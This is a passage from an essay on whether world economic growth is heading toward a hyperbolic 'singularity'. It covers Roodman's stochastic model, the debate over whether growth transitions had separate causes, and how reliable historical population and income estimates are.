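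This comparison is valuable because it tests the mechanism separately from the shape of the world total. But it covers only a handful of societies, and those with the most people also had the most land, with more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The ranking can't determine B either, since any positive value would put the largest population first. It is also compatible with growth in steps, if a larger population is more likely to stumble on a new growth mode. Roodman considered fitting his model to each region separately but decided the data could not support it. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that a separate fit would add little, and the estimates for the Americas before European contact are too few and too uncertain.

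### Adding chance to the curve

Von Foerster's equation does not account for random shocks. A plague or a lost war reduces output, and under a power law a smaller economy also grows more slowly afterwards, so the effects of early shocks last for centuries. Kremer's regression includes an error term for each interval but does not model how shocks build up within an interval. This matters when some intervals last five years and others last thousands.

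Roodman's model adds random shocks at every instant. He wrote it up in 2020 with data to 2019, and posted the paper on a preprint server in May 2026. The equation is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here Y is GWP and dY is its change over a very short time, dt. The first bracket contains von Foerster's term and a second term, δ × Y, for steady losses such as wear and forgotten skills. In the last term, dW is a new random shock drawn at each instant, with a variance that adds up in proportion to time, and σ sets the overall size of the shocks.

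Roodman chose this form of randomness mainly for convenience. The earlier substitution, x = Y^(−B), turns the equation into one that economists use to model interest rates. Mathematicians have worked out the exact probabilities for that equation, so Roodman can calculate how likely each estimate of GWP is given the one before it, however many years separate the two. He then looks for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole record most likely, giving the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

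His preferred fit starts in 10,000 BCE and uses 35 data points, with one every ten years after 1950. It gives a B of 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so exponential growth fits far worse. Most of the actual figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories, but the misses come in runs, which a correct model would not produce.

The fitted values imply that luck mattered a great deal early on. For an economy the size of the world's in 10,000 BCE, they give growth of about 0.016% a year and random swings of about 0.5% in a typical year. Because the swings partly cancel out, growth accumulates faster than they do, but it takes about a thousand years to catch up. The simulated histories therefore take off at very different times. In a set of twenty, one takes off by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE.

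For an economy the size of the world's in 2019, the same values imply swings of about 10% in a typical year. This is clearly too much, since growth since 1950 has stayed between about −1% and 7%. The equation ties the size of the shocks to the size of the economy in a fixed way, and Roodman acknowledges that this may distort the model's estimate of how random history has been.

He had hoped that randomness would make an infinite outcome possible but not certain. But starting from GWP in 2019, the fitted model gives a probability of only about 1 in 10^69 that output never reaches infinity, and the median date for reaching infinity is 2047. That probability assumes that the equation is correct, which is far less certain.

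### How far the date moves

The median date depends on which data Roodman includes. (Standard errors are in brackets.)

| Series | Starts in | Data after 1950 | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP (preferred) | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |
| GWP | 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| GWP | 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
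| GWP | 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
| Population | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |

Using yearly data after 1950 lowers the estimate of B and makes the projected date later. Roodman suspects that booms and recessions cause this. A good year tends to be followed by a weaker one as the economy returns to its trend, and in the model this looks like larger economies growing more slowly. He therefore prefers data at ten-year intervals.

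The model does not suit the series that starts in 1 million BCE. Fitted to the full million years, with yearly data after 1950, it implies a 98% chance that humanity would never have taken off. In one set of 99 simulated histories, only one took off. It's possible that humanity was very lucky, and that without such luck nobody would be around to study the question. Roodman also allows that the model is too simple, and that one set of parameter values cannot describe both the time before language and the time after it.

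The population row has nearly the same B as the preferred fit for output, but its date is 128 years later. The time left also depends on the current growth rate, and population now grows at only about 1% a year. Roodman attributes the delay to the worldwide fall in birth rates.

Kremer's estimate of B, 1.22, is more than twice Roodman's estimate for population. Roodman tested both methods on artificial histories in which the true B was 0.552. His estimates typically missed by 0.05 and Kremer's by 0.136, but Kremer's were only 0.02 too high on average, so the difference in method alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Kremer's data stopped in 1960, when population growth was close to its peak, while Roodman's include the six decades of slower growth that followed.

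The date also depends on when the data end. With the data cut off in 2000, Roodman's preferred approach gives a B of 0.595 and a median year of 2031. Substituting DeLong's figures for GWP gives 2022, which has already passed. Adding 19 more years of data made the preferred date 16 years later, so the singularity was almost as far away in 2019 as it had been in 2000. The method has therefore predicted the date poorly, although B changed little.

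### From the last doubling to infinity

A simpler calculation needs only B and the length of the last doubling. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019. If B is 0.55, each doubling takes 2^(−0.55), or 68%, as long as the one before. The next would take 13 years, and the ones after that 9, 6 and 4. Output would reach eight times its 2019 level in about 2047, and all the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, would fit in by 2060:

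19 × 0.68 / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 41 years

(The unrounded ratio, 0.683, gives 41.) If B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the total is 19 years, which gives 2038.

With the same B of 0.55, Roodman's fitted median is 2047, thirteen years earlier than the simple sum gives, because the two calculations start from different growth rates. The simple sum uses the actual rate over the last doubling, about 3.7% a year. Roodman's model uses the rate its curve assigns to an economy of that size, which is about 7% with his values of s and B. The curve is fitted to the whole record since 10,000 BCE, and growth in recent decades has been well below the rate it implies.

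At 7% growth and without randomness, the fitted curve would reach infinity about 25 years after 2019. Random shocks delay the median to 28 years. They therefore slightly reduce the difference from the simple sum rather than explain it.

Giving more weight to recent experience produces a later date. Output grew by 2.9% in 2019, and starting from that rate, a B of 0.55 puts the singularity about 63 years later, in 2082. People who agree on B can therefore disagree by decades about the date, depending on whether they expect growth to return to the long-run curve or to accelerate from its 2019 rate.

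### What an infinite forecast can mean

Roodman follows Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue that a singularity in a model is a sign of an approaching change of regime, so he doesn't expect infinite output. Some factor that could safely be left out of the model at low growth rates becomes important as growth speeds up.

Delay is one such factor. The equation assumes that every discovery spreads instantly and immediately contributes to the next. This assumption does little harm when growth is 1% a year, but at 1% an hour, the months it takes to build a factory would matter a great deal. In the four-input example, which moves forward one generation at a time, output goes from 36 to 1,764 and keeps rising, but it is finite after any number of generations. Delays therefore rule out infinite output but not an extremely large economy. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to such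 an economy.

People also change their behaviour, whereas the model fixes how they divide output between consumption and investment, regardless of how rich they become or what they expect to happen. That simplification is reasonable for an economy near a steady state but poor for one that grows several-fold in a decade.

Growth also faces physical limits. The economy runs on energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. In one simulation, Roodman adds a stock of natural resources that slowly renews itself but shrinks as output grows. At first the stock grows, which helps the economy take off about a thousand years earlier than it would without it. But the economy then uses up resources far faster than they renew, and output falls to almost nothing. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, particularly since the simulated people never respond to the shortage. Still, the simulation shows that a model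 can reproduce past acceleration without predicting infinite output.

A gentler ending is also possible. Golosovsky describes a change that the physicist Sergei Kapitza made to von Foerster's curve. On the original curve with B = 1, the number of people added each year is C / (t_c − t)^2, where C is a constant, and it becomes infinite at t_c. Kapitza added the square of a human generation, about 45 years, to the bottom of the fraction:

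dN/dt = C / [(t_c − t)^2 + 45^2]

Long before t_c, the extra term is too small to notice. Near t_c it keeps the yearly increase finite, and afterwards the increase shrinks again. With von Foerster's value of C, population would level off at about 12.6 billion. Two curves can therefore agree for almost all of history and then diverge, and we can't tell from the older data which is right.

Golosovsky suspects that the change of regime has already happened. He compares it to a phase transition, like water freezing, and dates it to the 1960s, when growth in both population and output per head peaked. If he is right, the power law describes growth well only up to that point.

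Roodman concludes more generally that the human economy is unstable. He illustrates this with two simulations that are identical except for a difference of about 0.3% in the initial stocks of technology, capital and education. The economy with the larger stocks stagnates for thousands of years and then takes off around 1800, while the other never escapes poverty. He takes the singularity to mean that the world is likely to move away from steady growth, whether towards a boom, a collapse or a mixture of the two.

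This interpretation is easier to defend than a specific date but much harder to test. Both a boom and a collapse would fit it, and only a long period of steady growth would count against it. Roodman allows that the steady growth of the past two centuries may be a temporary departure from the curve, but he doesn't say how long it would have to last before he considered it permanent.

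## The view that each transition had its own causes

If farming and industry sped up growth for unrelated reasons, those two accelerations are a poor guide to a third. Most of the argument for separate causes is about industry, for which the evidence is better than for farming.

### Garfinkel's test of the power law

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel tests what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, which holds that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy (the case B = 1). The rival hypothesis is a "phase transition", in which growth changed pace once, over the few centuries around the industrial revolution, because a barrier fell or a new feedback began.

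Both hypotheses allow for faster growth after 1700, so Garfinkel thinks only earlier data can distinguish them. He therefore gives little weight to Kremer's estimate that B is about 1. Kremer's data include the industrial revolution, and a single jump in growth would also produce a positive B. Roodman thinks this gives Kremer too little credit, because Kremer also checked whether his model's errors looked like independent noise. A sudden jump would tend to produce long runs of errors in the same direction.

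Garfinkel fitted the power law to estimates of world population, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later figures one at a time. B is significantly less than 1, but it does not become significantly greater than 0 until the data reach about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. If he weights each estimate by the length of time it covers, B is above 0 for most of the period. That result comes mostly from the growth figure for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began, and disappears if he leaves that figure out.

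If the population figures are reliable, this is decent evidence against B = 1, but it is much weaker evidence against acceleration in general. The top of the interval is only just below Roodman's estimate of 0.55, so the regression favours exponential growth without excluding a somewhat flatter power law. Roodman objected that any B above 0 leads to a singularity, so testing B = 1 doesn't address the important question. Garfinkel agreed, and admitted that his essay had mixed the two versions. He also puts little weight on his own regressions, because he regards many of the population figures as close to armchair guesses. He concludes that nobody knows much about pre-modern growth rates, and that there is therefore less reason to expect an explosion than the hyperbola suggests.

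If the hyperbola is wrong, he suspects that growth within each era was too irregular to fit a simple formula such as Hanson's exponentials. He also suspects that each era had a rough ceiling on how fast growth could go. Among foragers, human evolution and changes in climate probably explain most of the variation in population, and people who keep moving camp can't accumulate much capital. Farmers could clear land, breed better crops and keep more draught animals, so their ceiling was higher. But nearly all their energy still came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but a waterwheel could only drive machinery right next to it. Fossil fuels, and ways of storing and transmitting energy, removed much of this limit.

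Modern differences between countries give the idea some support. By Garfinkel's rough estimate, South Korea's economy grew about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, and population size cannot explain the gap. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth far below what is possible, and growth can surge when they change. Before the industrial revolution, every country may have faced barriers that only some face now. But the ceiling hypothesis would fit almost any record, because Garfinkel offers no way to estimate a ceiling except from how fast the economy grew beneath it.

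### Models of a single escape

Some economists have built models in which an economy stays near subsistence for thousands of years and then permanently rises above it. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) presents the best-known of these models, which centers on parents' choice between having more children and educating them better.

In the model, each parent has a fixed amount of time to divide between work and children. Once income is comfortably above subsistence,

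children per parent = time for children / (basic time per child + schooling time per child)

For example, a parent who spends 30% of their time on children, at 15% per child, raises two. If schooling takes another 15% per child, the parent raises one. (Each child in the model has a single parent, so one child per parent keeps the population constant.)

Schooling is more worthwhile when technology changes quickly. Children can learn what they need by watching their parents if farming methods stay the same for generations, but when methods change quickly, what the parents know goes out of date and children benefit from being taught how to judge new methods for themselves. Parents therefore choose no schooling at all when technological progress is slower than some minimum pace. The pace of progress, in turn, depends on the number of people and how educated they are.

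The escape then happens in stages:

- While the population is small, technology improves very slowly and nobody goes to school. Better technology leads to more people, and income per head stays put.
- The growing population gradually speeds up progress, until it passes the pace at which schooling begins to pay.
- Educated people improve technology faster, which makes schooling more valuable still. Incomes rise, and at first people use some of the extra income to have more children, so population growth also rises.
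- Once families are well above subsistence, higher incomes no longer lead them to spend more of their time on children, while the demand for schooling keeps rising. Birth rates fall, and most further growth shows up as higher income per head.

Western Europe went through roughly this sequence. Galor and Weil report that population growth absorbed two-thirds of the growth in output between 1500 and 1820, 40% between 1820 and 1870, and 20% between 1929 and 1990. In England and Wales, average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in the first years of the nineteenth century to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Births per woman of childbearing age in England fell by almost 30% between the 1870s and the 1900s. But Galor and Weil built their model to reproduce this history, so the match does little to test the model.

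The trigger is population size, which works through the same loop between people and ideas that Kremer used. The model therefore fits the separate-causes reading only partly. It treats the industrial transition as a one-off, but one that a scale effect makes inevitable given enough time. It differs from Kremer's account more in what happens afterwards. If population levels off, schooling, technological progress and growth in income per head all settle at constant rates. If population keeps growing, progress continues to speed up, and if it shrinks, progress slows. Galor and Weil do not firmly predict which will happen. Economists call this approach unified growth theory, and Galor (2025) also uses it to explain why some countries are so much richer than others, tracing part of the gap to forces in the distant past.

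In Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, neither schooling nor population size sets off the change. People can produce the same good in two ways, on family farms that need land or in factories that don't. With K for capital, L for labour and T for land,

farm output = A × K^φ × L^μ × T^(1−φ−μ)

factory output = F × K^θ × L^(1−θ)

where A and F measure how productive each method is. The exponents are shares between 0 and 1. Doubling capital and labour doubles factory output but less than doubles farm output, because the amount of land is fixed. Both A and F rise at constant percentage rates, for reasons outside the model.

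At first F is so low that a factory would lose money. It becomes profitable only when

F > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

where w is the wage and r is the cost of renting capital. In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbs every improvement in farming, so w and r stay constant and the right-hand side never moves. F keeps rising, so factories must eventually pay. If F starts at a hundredth of the required level and grows by 0.5% a year, for instance, the first factory opens after about 920 years. Until then, nobody could tell from output figures that a change was coming.

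Labour and capital then move into factories, land matters less and less, and growth in income per head approaches a constant rate. In support, Hansen and Prescott note that the value of farmland in the United States fell from 88% of a year's output in 1870 to 9% in 1990. But they assume that factory productivity rises at a constant rate, so the model's steady final growth isn't evidence that modern growth will stay steady. The model also doesn't rule out a third method of production that needs as little labour as a factory needs land. If one existed, people would adopt it once it became profitable, and growth could change pace again.

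Charles Jones's model of 2001 includes both the loop between people and ideas and improvements in institutions, such as property rights that let inventors keep more of what their inventions earn. The timing of the escape then depends on politics and law as well as population size. Since new ideas come from people, growth in income per head eventually depends on population growth once institutions have stopped improving. This makes a slowdown more natural than another acceleration, at least as long as people do the inventing.

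### Why Britain, and why then

A model in which escape is inevitable does not explain why it happened where it did. Most of the important inventions of the industrial revolution came from Britain, which had a tiny share of the world's people and until recently had been an economic backwater. China had roughly 30 times as many people and was about as advanced, yet Garfinkel reports that historians generally think its technology barely progressed in the same period. If more people meant more inventions, China would have been the more likely place for them.

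China's population did surge, but he attributes this largely to expanding markets and to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land too poor for rice or wheat. Much of China's growth over the previous 1,500 years had similar sources, including an early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and the draining of marshes for paddy fields. None of this growth required a steady supply of new machines. China had also come close to industrial-scale production before. By one estimate Garfinkel mentions, it produced about as much iron and steel around the year 1000 as Europe did in 1700. That boom faded, as earlier ones had elsewhere, so historians have to explain why Britain's continued.

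Robert Allen explains England's industrialisation through the prices of labour and fuel. In Garfinkel's summary, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, while the country had large, accessible coal deposits and people already burned coal instead of wood. Machines that saved labour and used coal were therefore worth developing in England, though they would have lost money almost anywhere else. Work in trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and count. Once the machines were good enough, other countries could copy them, and growth no longer depended on the trade boom that had started it.

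Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, emphasises the growth of what he calls useful knowledge. Craftsmen had long known that certain techniques worked, but not why, which made the techniques hard to improve or apply elsewhere, so progress tended to stop. In eighteenth-century Europe, people who studied nature and people who made things began to learn from each other. Mokyr thinks this needed a culture that believed in progress, and institutions that stopped established interests from blocking it. Some historians look further back, to Europe's division into many competing states, whose rulers tried different arrangements and had reason to copy the ones that worked.

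These accounts overlap, and there is no agreed way to determine how much each explains. They also have different implications for future growth. The combination of cheap coal and expensive labour was a local accident, and countries can use up the gains from copying British machines, but the habit of connecting science with production has no obvious end. When economists revived fears of slow growth and stagnation in the 2010s, Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, described their forecasts as "doomster". So a historian can attribute the industrial revolution to specific causes without expecting growth to fade.

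### Why people began to farm

The origins of farming are even harder to explain, since the first farmers left no written account of their reasons. One explanation is that the warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age ended, about 11,700 years ago, made it less risky to depend on crops. This would explain why peoples in the Near East, China and the Americas, who had no contact with each other, all took up farming within several thousand years, after a far longer time in which nobody had.

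In another account, foragers became so numerous that they ran short of large game and had to farm to get more food from each piece of land, even though farming was harder work. In a third, people first settled in places with plentiful wild food, then changed the plants around them by harvesting and replanting over many generations, without ever deciding to become farmers. All three accounts could be partly right, and the importance of each may have differed between regions.

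The view that each transition had its own causes is stronger if climate, rather than population pressure, determined when farming began. The date would then not be evidence about how growth depends on the size of the economy. If population pressure determined it, farming would be an example of a scale effect, and only the industrial transition could still support the view.

### Simple curves against detailed histories

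To illustrate how much a simple curve leaves out, Garfinkel imagines the world of 10,000 BCE enlarged until it holds as many people as today's, all still foraging. If growth depends mainly on the number of people, the foragers' total output should soon be growing faster than ours. Assuming growth is proportional to population, the figures in Roodman's series imply that an economy of 7.6 billion foragers would grow by more than 8% a year. Garfinkel admits that the example is unfair, because Kremer's model can also let advanced technology speed up further progress, and the foragers wouldn't have any. But he doubts that changes in institutions, culture and energy are minor enough to treat as noise around a population trend.

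Roodman replies that economists usually define technology to include institutions and culture, since the term covers anything that affects how much people produce from given inputs. More people can also mean more societies trying different laws and customs, and more examples to copy. Garfinkel isn't persuaded that institutions accumulate the way inventions do. He has a point, since a country can lose good institutions quickly, while people rarely lose a useful tool.

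Paul Christiano's complaint that historians offer too many causes also applies to Garfinkel, who lists seven ways in which farming economies differed from modern ones, including their dependence on plants for energy and their lack of organised research. Suppose that seven changes each doubled the growth rate, raising it 128-fold in total. If they all came within a century, the growth rate would jump. If they were spread over a thousand years, it would double about every 140 years, which would look much like continuous acceleration. The list therefore supports a sudden transition only if something made the changes happen together.

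Garfinkel gives two answers. The first is that historians commonly believe the changes happened within a few centuries, and one can accept this without knowing why. The second is that the changes weren't independent, because in accounts like Allen's each helps to cause the next. Christiano replies that whether the changes happened together is what is in dispute, so listing them adds no support for a sudden change. He adds that if a trade boom had already sped up growth before Allen's tipping point, he would most like to predict that earlier acceleration.

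Neither side's argument is conclusive. A chain of causes gives Christiano some of what he asks for, but even Garfinkel finds the historians' causal diagrams "never all that satisfying". Christiano treats China's failure to industrialise first as noise. He thinks China could well have been growing fast within another 500 years, and random delays of that length are normal in Roodman's model. That may be true, but a model that allows so much room for chance is compatible with nearly anything historians find.

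### What separate causes imply for the next change

On this view, growth could either speed up or slow down. The world economy has grown at a few per cent a year since industrialisation, but some other development might raise that rate again, or the causes behind it might run out. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, points out that every improvement has a finite effect. Tractors raise output on the first farms that adopt them, then on less suitable ones, until every farm has one. Growth continues only while new improvements keep arriving. Another participant suggested that the supply of transformative inventions is finite and that the past 200 years used up most of it, which would bring growth back towards zero.

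Garfinkel does not think his view makes another acceleration unlikely. Even someone fully convinced that growth comes in episodes could note that the growth rate has jumped twice and estimate the chance that it will jump at least once more. He thinks that chance should be above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions, though lower than the hyperbola would imply. But this estimate has no time limit, and the odds for any particular century depend on how one measures the wait for the next jump.

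A third acceleration hardly looks due if the wait is measured in years, since about 11,800 years passed between 10,000 BCE and 1820 and only about 200 have passed since. The two periods are much closer if measured in doublings of output, which doubled almost nine times in the first and almost seven times in the second. Christiano prefers to count doublings because he expects the time between accelerations to shrink as growth speeds up. Another participant noted that Garfinkel's regressions in effect give every year the same weight. Two past transitions are too few to show which measure is right, and the choice affects whether a third looks due more than any detail about coal or wages does.

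Roodman defends the simple curve as one view among several. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often forecast better if they set aside the details of their own case and look at how similar cases turned out, as when someone planning a building project asks how long other projects took. Roodman thinks long-run curves can be useful in the same way, especially when experts average them with forecasts that use more detail. Garfinkel accepts the principle but draws a different lesson. He says that when a growth rate has recently risen, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits, but more often than not the rise turns out to have been a one-off. This is a hunch, since he gives no count of such cases.

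Roodman also observes that giving his model even a tiny weight makes the expected value of future output infinite, because any fraction of infinity is infinite. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives no reason to choose one weight over another. Someone who gives the model a 1% chance of being right gets only about a 1% chance of explosive growth from it, even though expected output is infinite.

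In Cold Takes, Karnofsky explains that his main argument for another acceleration comes from growth theory, which implies that fully automating both research and production could make growth explode, whatever happened in 3000 BCE. He uses the historical record only to make that more believable. Christiano relies on history even less, drawing from it only a "maybe, maybe not" about a coming acceleration. That is enough to stop him assuming that the future will resemble the recent past, and he then looks at what is happening in technology.

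## Whether the historical estimates are good enough to decide

The three readings differ on whether growth sped up while most people were farmers, whether farming raised growth in the first place, and whether growth was already rising before the industrial revolution. Good historical figures could settle these questions. But modern scholars pieced the available figures together from rough evidence, often by adjusting other people's estimates, so a curve can fit the figures closely and still describe the past badly.

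### Where the population figures come from

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry 2023) describes three ways to estimate ancient populations. Geneticists can estimate when mutations in living people arose, and from that infer when populations grew or shrank. Archaeologists can compare how many bones, tools and pots people left behind in different periods. Neither method yet gives reliable world totals, so the long series depend on the third, which Newberry calls educated guesswork. At best, researchers add up regional figures and adjust them in light of other evidence, and at worst they choose numbers that suit a story about history.

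Roodman's population series begins with three guesses that Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. From 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE it follows McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas. McEvedy and Jones based their own estimate of earlier population partly on how densely gorillas live today, and joked that on rare occasions they had just "pulled figures out of the sky". From 1500 the series follows Maddison. Population rises by a quarter between 1400 and 1500, more than in any earlier century in the series, and some of that jump may come from the change of source.

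Later authors mostly reused these numbers. McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from the 1940s, and Kremer and Maddison relied on McEvedy and Jones. HYDE, a database that climate researchers use, also draws on their atlas. Newberry found that the two sources' figures for the years before the mid-twentieth century are almost identical. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel traces all of Kremer's figures between 10,000 and 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

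Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but historians copy estimates from one another, so this agreement is weak evidence that the totals are right.

Some of the figures were also produced by assuming the growth rates that people now try to estimate from them. The demographer John Durand graded the estimates in Colin Clark's 1967 history of population from A to D. Most got a D, meaning that Clark had assumed a growth rate instead of using evidence about the time and place. Apart from those for China, no estimate for a date before 1750 got better than a C. Another demographer, Jean-Noël Biraben, wrote that he had drawn a curve through the published figures for each country and extended it into the past. A smooth curve fitted to such numbers may just reproduce the one that the demographer drew.

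### Where the income figures come from

Roodman fills the gaps in Maddison's income figures by letting income move with population, and he admits that this can get the direction of change wrong. In his series, income per head falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, even though the Black Death probably made the survivors in Europe better off.

Bradford DeLong, whose output series Hanson adapted, instead estimated early incomes from population growth rates. Between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, income per head was higher when population was growing faster, by about $1,165 for each percentage point of growth. DeLong applied this relation to Kremer's population figures back to 1 million BCE. A population growing at 0.1% a year would then have an income per head about $117 higher than one that wasn't growing. Roodman doubts that the relation holds so far back, because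 it comes from a period when people were escaping the Malthusian economy and DeLong applied it to people still in one.

Maddison's later estimates allow a partial check on DeLong's. Maddison has world income per head falling from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500. DeLong's method has it rising from $404 to $494 by 1000, then only to $512 by 1500. With the same population figures, the estimated growth of world output over the first millennium is about 0.04% a year using Maddison's incomes and 0.07% using DeLong's. Neither figure is a measurement, so the difference shows only how much the estimate depends on the method.

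DeLong also published a version of his estimates in which output grows an extra fourfold between 1800 and 2000, to allow for better and more varied goods that ordinary statistics miss. Roodman rejects this adjustment because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and nobody has measured by how much. Correcting only the modern period makes the industrial revolution look sharper than it was. AI Impacts used DeLong's figures without the adjustment. Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, which seems to include it. His output grows 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, while Roodman's figures imply about 17-fold, and the adjustment's extra doubling per century would account for most of the difference. Without the adjustment, Hanson's 15-year doubling time for industry would be nearly 18 years, which makes little difference to a forecast of doubling times in weeks.

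The problems with Hanson's two prehistoric figures are larger. For 750,000 BCE he used half a million people, a 1984 estimate by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman noticed that Weiss's inputs, an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres and a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre, actually give 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake. It isn't obvious which number is wrong, but 9.65 million would be more than twice the usual figure for 10,000 BCE, so the error may be in the density, and half a million may be a reasonable total.

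Hanson's other figure, about 10,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, so it may leave out many others who lived at the same time but left no descendants. If the true total was 100,000, the population doubled about every 370,000 years before farming, instead of every 224,000. The speed-up from hunting to farming would then be about 410-fold instead of 246-fold, and the shortest of Hanson's preferred forecasts for the next doubling time would drop from nine days to less than six.

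### How far the growth rates could be off

HYDE's population estimates have rough error margins of plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700, 5% for 1900 and 1% for 2000. HYDE gives no confidence level for these margins, and the first, taken literally, includes a population of zero. Roodman interpolates linearly between the dates, which gives a margin of about 46% for 1000 CE.

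In Roodman's series, the population was 168 million in 1 CE and 265 million in 1000 CE. With these margins, the first figure could be between 42 and 294 million, and the second between 144 and 386 million. So the population might have halved over the millennium or grown ninefold. The same calculation for other periods gives the following growth rates, in per cent a year.

| Period | From the estimates themselves | Lowest within the margins | Highest within the margins |
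|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 1 to 1000 CE | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1000 to 1700 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 1700 to 1900 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

These are extreme cases, because they require one estimate to be much too high and the next much too low. If McEvedy and Jones made all ancient populations too small by the same proportion, the growth rates between them would still be right. But a less extreme error could change the sign of the growth rate for the first millennium. If the figure for 1000 CE is correct, the population shrank if the true figure for 1 CE was more than 58% above the estimate, which is well inside the margin.

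Growth after 1700 was clearly faster than in any earlier period in the table. The ranges for the earlier periods overlap so much that the growth rate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### Whether growth sped up while people farmed

A power law predicts that the growth rate rose during the farming era as the economy grew. The population series appears to show this, with growth averaging 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.064% from then until 1500. But in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Paul Christiano conceded that a 50% error in the figure for 1 CE would be enough to erase the acceleration. If 252 million people were alive then instead of 168 million, the two rates would be 0.041% and 0.037%, a slight slowdown.

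Christiano accepts that this removes some support for his view, but says it also removes some evidence against it. A smooth power law does not predict the slow growth of the first millennium, but the estimate of that growth depends on the same doubtful figure. He thinks that only the series for China is good enough to count as evidence by itself, and that continuous acceleration fits it reasonably well once one averages over the ups and downs.

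Nielsen (2015) makes the boldest claim to the contrary in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*. He plots 1 divided by the population, which falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. He finds three such lines, from 10,000 to 500 BCE, from 500 to 1200 CE and from 1400 to 1950, which together cover about 89% of the period. He concludes that there was no stagnation followed by a takeoff, and that the industrial revolution had no effect on population growth.

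The lines are much less continuous than this suggests. By Nielsen's own figures, growth rose to 0.25% a year by 500 BCE and had fallen to 0.07% a thousand years later. His first curve reaches infinity around 100 BCE, the second around 2013 and the third around 2037. Each curve needs two adjustable numbers, and the breaks between them need at least four dates. That makes at least ten adjustable numbers, more than the eight in Hanson's models.

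Published estimates are mostly within 10% of their average after 400 CE, but because their authors copied from each other, this agreement is not the sign of "exceptionally good quality" that Nielsen takes it to be. He also argues that a stagnant population would show random fluctuations, so their absence from the data counts against stagnation. But a series with one entry every few centuries, some of them read off a smooth curve, could not show such fluctuations even if they were large.

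### Whether farming raised growth at all

By the usual figures, forager populations hardly grew over the long run, and farming populations grew by about 0.1% a year. Archaeologists can check this without relying on McEvedy and Jones. They use radiocarbon dating, which estimates the age of old charcoal, bone or seeds from how much radioactive carbon remains. More people leave more of this material, so the number of dated samples from each period gives a rough idea of how the population changed.

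Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging, to estimate population growth in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*. Because each date is uncertain by some decades, they spread each one over the years it might belong to and added up the results. They also corrected for older material being more likely to have decayed or washed away. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the foragers' numbers grew by 0.041% a year, with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points, doubling about every 1,700 years. Earlier studies had found about the same rate among Europeans who were farming or taking up farming.

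If that is right, forager populations could grow as fast as those of early farmers, and a change of climate or something in human biology may have determined the growth rate of both. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, called the study compelling. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* (2017) supports it with evidence from across the Atlantic. It found that the number of radiocarbon dates from Europe and the Near East rises steadily by 0.044% a year, or 0.034% after a correction for lost material, with no lasting break from the trend among the last foragers.

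This steady growth conflicts with the usual population series. McEvedy and Jones's atlas shows the world's population growing from 4 to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, but at 0.04% a year it would have grown more than sevenfold. The two sources agree almost exactly on the average rate over the ten thousand years to 1 CE, but the atlas puts nearly all the growth in the second half. Zahid and colleagues cite a close relative of the atlas, an earlier population database by the compilers of HYDE, as independent support for their rate. This support is weaker than it looks because only the averages agree. If growth really was steady throughout, much of the apparent acceleration in the early farming era disappears.

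Other archaeologists do find that farming sped up population growth. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) looked at the share of young people among skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries. When women have more children, young people make up more of the population and so more of the dead. The share rose after farming arrived. Radiocarbon dates from European sites also show faster growth, and the two measures are correlated.

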